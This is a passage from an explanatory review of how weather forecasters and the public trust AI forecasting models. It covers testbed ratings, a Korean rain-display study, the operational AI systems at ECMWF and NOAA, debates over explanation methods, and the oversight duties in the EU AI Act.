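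Some forecasters also had mistaken ideas about the technology. Several expected AI models to keep learning from their errors while in use, although most models stay the same until developers retrain them. A forecaster who believes a model has already corrected last month's mistake may stop watching for it. Another forecaster in the group thought AI guidance was free of human bias, but people had labelled the storm-type network's training images by hand, and they don't always agree on a storm's type.

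In the later interviews, forecasters described more hands-on experience and added more caveats to their support. Experience may have made them more discerning, but the early and late interviews were with different people, who forecast different hazards.

### Ratings from the testbed

Researchers often say that forecasters are reluctant to use machine learning because it is opaque. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025), in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, examined this idea with a survey at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* gives 133 participants, including researchers and students as well as forecasters. They rated how important various factors were in deciding whether a product would be useful to them, and indicated whether their answers changed for machine learning.

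Respondents gave similar answers about machine learning products and other products. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters hold AI to a special standard, though people who attend a testbed are probably more open to new tools than most. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics differed clearly on which factors they thought most important, so developers who design explanations around their own preferences may misjudge what forecasters need. The study recommends thorough training and products whose behaviour can be explained.

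At the 2024 testbed, Madsen and colleagues compared participants' opinions of global AI models with the models' performance. Participants rated seven-day-ahead forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet v2 and the GFS, the main US physics-based global model. The AI models started from the same kind of initial data as the GFS. McGovern reports that participants rated the GFS highest on average. GraphCast's ratings were statistically similar, and those of the other two were lower. Participants rated the GFS highest on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast highest on four.

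Participants preferred the GFS more often than it had the better objective score, probably because its maps contained more realistic detail. The detail may have misled them, since a sharp map can show convincing storms in the wrong places. But the objective scores could also be incomplete, because a blurred map can have a low average error and still hide the strong winds that a severe-weather forecaster is looking for. Either way, the ratings reflected something besides accuracy, even with no explanation on the screen.

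The results were quite different a year later. In *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025) again asked testbed participants to rate seven-day forecasts with the models' names hidden. Among the models started from GFS data, Pangu-Weather came first, and every AI model except Aurora scored above the GFS. Aurora's maps were much smoother than the others and often had very weak winds. Among those started from ECMWF data, AIFS scored highest, and most of the AI models came close to the ECMWF's physics-based model. The reason for the reversal is unclear, because the participants, the weather and the set of models all changed between the two years. Given such a reversal, it is risky to draw conclusions about forecasters' trust in AI from one season's ratings.

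In 2024, participants also rated what affected their trust in global AI models, and knowing the developers came last. The 16 forecasters in Cains and colleagues' study also left it out of the 13 features they called essential, yet 11 of them said that information about the developers made the model more trustworthy. A feature can raise forecasters' trust even if they don't consider it essential, so a heat map that few of them call essential could do the same once they see it.

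### Designing a display with Korean forecasters

In the US interviews, forecasters reacted to models that developers had already built. Kim and colleagues, who tested a rain-forecasting display on four Korean forecasters, began by asking what the display should explain. Between April 2022 and April 2023, they held 16 online meetings with the government institute that developed the network, and three in-person consultations with outside experts. They used a bank of questions that people commonly ask about AI systems, and reduced the answers to three requirements. The researchers acknowledge that other forecasters might have asked for something else.

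The first requirement was to know how well the rain network performs in different kinds of rain. Kim and colleagues trained a second network to classify each situation as no rain or as one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm. The display then shows how often the rain network detected that type of rain in the past and how often it raised a false alarm.

The classifier was right 93% of the time, but the researchers had little data. They had 280 examples of the most common type, a monsoon front over central Korea, and between 24 and 53 of each of the others. They kept a fifth of the data for testing, which leaves about five test cases for the rarest type, cyclones that bring rain inland. The rain network seemed to perform best on this type, but with so few examples, a forecaster shouldn't rely much on that result.

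The second requirement was to know the reasons for the output. Forecasters wanted to follow how rain cells move, grow and fade, and especially to find early signs of a developing storm so they could watch those places more closely. The researchers responded with attribution maps of the radar images. But even a perfectly faithful map would have met only part of the request, because radar mainly shows rain that already exists and can't show the moist air that will feed a new storm. The researchers acknowledge that, with only radar maps as weather input, the attributions could highlight little more than the sideways movement of rain cells.

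The third requirement was to know how far to trust the forecast at each place. The network sorts rain into three categories (none, light and heavy) and gives each category a raw score zₖ. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the display shows the highest one as the network's confidence. Networks trained in the usual way tend to be overconfident, so the researchers divided the scores at each point by a number T before calculating the confidence:

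q = maxₖ [exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)].

If the three scores are 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 87% when T is 1 and 67% when T is 2. The category with the highest score stays the same, so the correction changes the confidence but not the forecast. A small additional network learns from past cases which T to use at each point.

The correction reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 3 percentage points to 1 for one-hour forecasts, and from 32 points to 0.3 for six-hour forecasts. For four-hour forecasts, the gap only fell from 23 points to 17, so a forecaster who learned to trust the confidence display on one-hour forecasts could still be misled by it on four-hour ones.

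When the four forecasters tried clickable mock-ups, seeing performance by rainfall type and the confidence display both raised their trust somewhat. They also asked for such displays to connect with the systems they already use.

Performance by rainfall type was the only one of the three explanations that they did not reject for practical use. Like the verification statistics that impressed the US forecasters, it can give people a reason to doubt the model. For heavy rain, the network's F1 score falls from 0.60 at one hour to 0.13 at six, so a forecaster who sees the lower score beside a six-hour forecast of heavy rain has good reason to look for other evidence.

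## Explanations in deployed services and in regulation

Weather services now issue AI forecasts every day, though nobody has settled what explanations forecasters need. ECMWF in Europe and NOAA in the United States both run AI models operationally. In describing these models, both agencies mention charts and ranges of possible outcomes for forecasters, but not attribution maps.

### Which AI models are in service

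ECMWF runs its network AIFS in two forms. AIFS Single, operational since 25 February 2025, makes one forecast. AIFS ENS, operational since 1 July 2025, makes an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together show what might happen. Both run four times a day and forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF upgraded them on 12 May 2026, along with the physics-based model that still runs beside them (ECMWF, 2026). Florian Pappenberger, now head of ECMWF, has called the two kinds of model complementary and said users decide which suits their needs.

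NOAA runs three AI systems. AIGFS makes a single global forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble, and HGEFS combines AI forecasts with physics-based ones. CBS News reported that forecasters had access to them as soon as they became operational. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters are also using AI more and more.

The UK has moved more slowly. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* states that the agency uses no models based solely on AI in its operational output, although it has long used machine-learning techniques in its forecasting.

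| System | Status at the end of 2026 | What comes with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS (ECMWF) | Operational | Charts, and a range from 51 forecasts |
| AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS (NOAA) | Operational | A range of outcomes from the two ensembles |
| ProbSevere (US) | In use at local forecast offices | The predictors' values for each storm |
| AIFS-SUBS (ECMWF), up to six weeks ahead | Experimental | Charts of likely departures from normal |
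| Met Office | No purely AI model in operational output | – |

ProbSevere comes closest to explaining a forecast, but it lists values without attributing the forecast to them. Some forecasters may see more than the table shows, because national services can load ECMWF's data into their own software and display it as they like.

### What a range of forecasts can tell a forecaster

If 20 of AIGEFS's 31 forecasts predict heavy rain over a town, a forecaster can read this as a chance of about 65%, provided that the forecasts cover a realistic range of outcomes. They may not. NOAA's announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, says developers are still improving the ensemble's range. If the 31 forecasts are too similar, they will make the weather look more certain than it is.

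The range also shows only how far the forecasts disagree, not why, and an attribution map would not easily explain the disagreement. In the project that led to AIGEFS, NOAA built its ensemble from 31 saved versions of GraphCast, which it had trained further on recent US data. A map for one version would not explain the others. Averaging all 31 maps would hide the differences between the forecasts with heavy rain and those without, which a forecaster would probably most want to see.

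A plain caution can also help people interpret a forecast. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) includes a chart, made four weeks ahead, that forecasts temperatures about 1 °C above normal over most of Europe for Christmas week 2026. The caption states that forecasts at this range are highly uncertain and that the chart shows a shift in likelihood, not a precise forecast.

A record of past performance would help more, but it has to cover enough cases. AIFS-SUBS gets much of its skill from events that happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF left the years 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and used them for testing. Other services could build a record for rare hazards in the same way before putting a model into use. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) write in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that nobody has yet carried out a proper, in-depth assessment of AI models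 of global weather.

Frequent upgrades make this harder. AIFS Single reached version 2 after about 15 months, and ECMWF (2026) had tentatively planned version 3 for the last quarter of 2026. ECMWF also has to update AIFS whenever the physics-based system changes, since AIFS starts from that system's estimate of the current weather. A forecaster who has learned one version's weaknesses can't assume that the next version shares them, or that explanations of the old version apply to the new one.

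### Explanations for the people who build the models

Developers have clearer uses for explanations than forecasters do. In ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*, machine-learning scientist Jesper Dramsch calls explanation methods a potentially powerful tool for the centre's verification specialists. Dramsch's colleagues study how variables such as humidity and temperature affect one another in the model. They also test how well the model performs without certain observations, as it would have to if a satellite failed, and have found that the results can remain robust.

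The satellite test is a form of occlusion that removes a whole instrument instead of a patch of the map. It answers a practical question, and the removal is realistic because satellites do fail.

Some faults can be explained without an attribution method. Two early AI models, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, predicted the position of tropical cyclone Freddy well but got its peak pressure wrong. ECMWF traces this to how such models learn. A forecaster who knows about the weakness can allow for it when forecasting any cyclone.

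In their white paper for Destination Earth, Mahendran and colleagues also suggest using explanations to find out, after a bad forecast, why the model did not do better, and to estimate how much each type of observation reduces forecast errors. Those estimates could guide spending on satellites and weather stations. They add that such decisions should not rest on explanations alone, because one prediction can be explained in several ways.

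The second use may become easier. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes moving AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, to real-time running. An attribution for AIFS can trace a forecast back only to the gridded estimate of current weather that the model starts from, while one for AI-DOP can trace it to individual measurements. This would help an engineer who suspects a faulty satellite channel. A forecaster might find it harder to use, because many of these measurements are raw radiation readings rather than temperatures or winds.

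### What institutions expect of explanations

Mahendran and colleagues expect explanations to help operators too. They call explainability "essential for effective human oversight", as well as for trust and reliable decisions. Two ECMWF experts reviewed the white paper, but its views are not ECMWF policy.

They support the claim about trust with a 2024 review of research on trust in AI generally. For the claim about decisions, they describe no experiment in which forecasters did better with explanations than without. They also acknowledge that explanations can be unstable and that many evaluations rely on anecdotes or subjective judgement. This may be why they recommend evaluating explanation methods as well as adopting them.

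They describe a different source of trust in physics-based models. These models, they write, gained acceptance through long use and have become so complex that even experts can't intuitively understand every prediction. They suggest that being able in theory to trace a forecast back to physical laws could be enough to raise trust. If so, trust could rise even if nobody had traced the forecast, and it would rise just as much if the forecast was wrong.

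The white paper also raises a security problem. An attacker who can alter a model's input could change the forecast without changing the explanation, or the reverse. In the first case, a forecaster who checked the explanation would find nothing unusual. Such attacks on weather models remain theoretical and would usually require a security breach, but because they are possible, a familiar-looking explanation does not prove that the input is sound.

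In a *Nature Geoscience* paper, Dramsch and colleagues call for wider use of explanations across the earth sciences. According to ECMWF, they drew on a literature search, case studies and focus groups, and found that 25.5% of research papers mentioned AI, but only 6.1% mentioned explainable AI. People who work on natural hazards prioritized explanations only when paying users or funders required them, citing a lack of time and resources.

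This is good evidence that researchers seldom use explanations, but it doesn't show that using them more would improve hazard forecasts. The paper recommends that funders and reviewers consider explainability when they assess projects. If they only check that an explanation is present, a developer could satisfy them with a plausible map that nobody has tested.

In *Unbox Responsible GeoAI*, Li and Knoblauch (2026) argue that people who use AI to map disasters have a professional duty to justify decisions about who gets help, and that a black box prevents them from doing so. This argument from accountability holds even if explanations don't improve decisions, but only if the explanations are faithful, because an official who justified an evacuation with an unfaithful heat map would be giving the public a false reason.

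### The case against explanations for users

Saleh Afroogh and colleagues argue in their 2026 critique that explanations designed to win users' trust can worsen over-reliance. Afroogh also led the 2024 review that the white paper cites in support of explanations. The two papers are compatible, because explanations can raise trust without making it better justified.

The critique's evidence is uneven. It cites research on language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which is direct evidence of persuasion, though not in forecasting. It also cites the chest X-ray trial, in which clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased AI's estimates with heat maps. But they did no better when they saw the estimates without heat maps, so the trial doesn't show that explanations made over-reliance worse.

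Afroogh and colleagues also draw on Hoffman's study of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations. Interactive systems that adapted to the user helped people understand the AI the most, but developers used this approach the least.

They argue on theoretical grounds that an explanation of a complex model can't be both faithful and easy to understand, because one that includes everything the model does overwhelms the user and a simple one misrepresents the model. But a simple statement can be faithful without being complete. For ECMWF's GraphDOP, for example, one can say exactly which observations were too far away to affect a forecast, though this explains only a small part of the forecast.

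Afroogh and colleagues compare their alternative, testing and certification by experts, with the approval of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Doctors have prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it is effective. Weather services can similarly compare every forecast with what happened. However, a certificate describes performance over many cases, so a forecaster can't use it to identify which of tonight's storms the model has misjudged. An explanation would have to make that possible to be worth the forecaster's time.

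The white paper and the critique agree that explanation methods can help developers find faults, but disagree about the methods' value to end users. Neither tests its view on working forecasters.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for AI according to risk. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Mahendran and colleagues quote two points from it. Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Under point (c), they must be able "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

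Under point (b), which the quotation omits, overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (the Act calls this automation bias). Under further points, they must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system.

None of these points requires an attribution map. A storm model's track record would help with both (a) and (c). An attribution map might also help with (c), but it would work against (b) if it made forecasters accept more wrong warnings.

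As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

Either way, the Act may not affect official weather warnings. Mahendran and colleagues say it doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. They cite no article for this, and the Act has no general exemption for public authorities. A simpler reason is that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include weather forecasting. The list does include safety components in the supply of water or electricity and systems that dispatch emergency services, so the Act might still cover a forecasting model built into one of those.

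The white paper recommends that weather services adopt voluntary codes of conduct that include human oversight. A code that followed the whole of Article 14 would commit a service to guarding against over-reliance as well as providing interpretation tools. The service would have to record how often forecasters accepted guidance that turned out to be wrong to know whether it was preventing over-reliance.

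### Confidence among the public

Public confidence in AI forecasts is a separate question from forecasters' reliance on them. In 2026, the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports that 11% were very confident in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30% for traditional ones. In the Met Office's broader figures, about 40% were confident making decisions based on AI forecasts, compared with about 80% for physics-based ones.

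These answers concern forecasts that most respondents had never knowingly used. According to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, about 45% thought AI forecasts would be accurate, compared with 78% for physics-based forecasts. But around a fifth said they didn't know how accurate AI would be, compared with fewer than 1% for physics-based models. Excluding those who didn't know about AI, roughly 56% expected it to be accurate. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism" and expects confidence to grow with direct experience.

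The survey did not test whether explanations would change people's minds, and it provides no evidence about professional forecasters, who can compare a model with observations every day. The Met Office also asks people what they did after severe weather. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people in the area said they had known about it, and 97% of those, or about 93% of everyone in the area, said they had acted on it. These answers are a better guide to how much the public relies on warnings than answers about a forecast people have never used.
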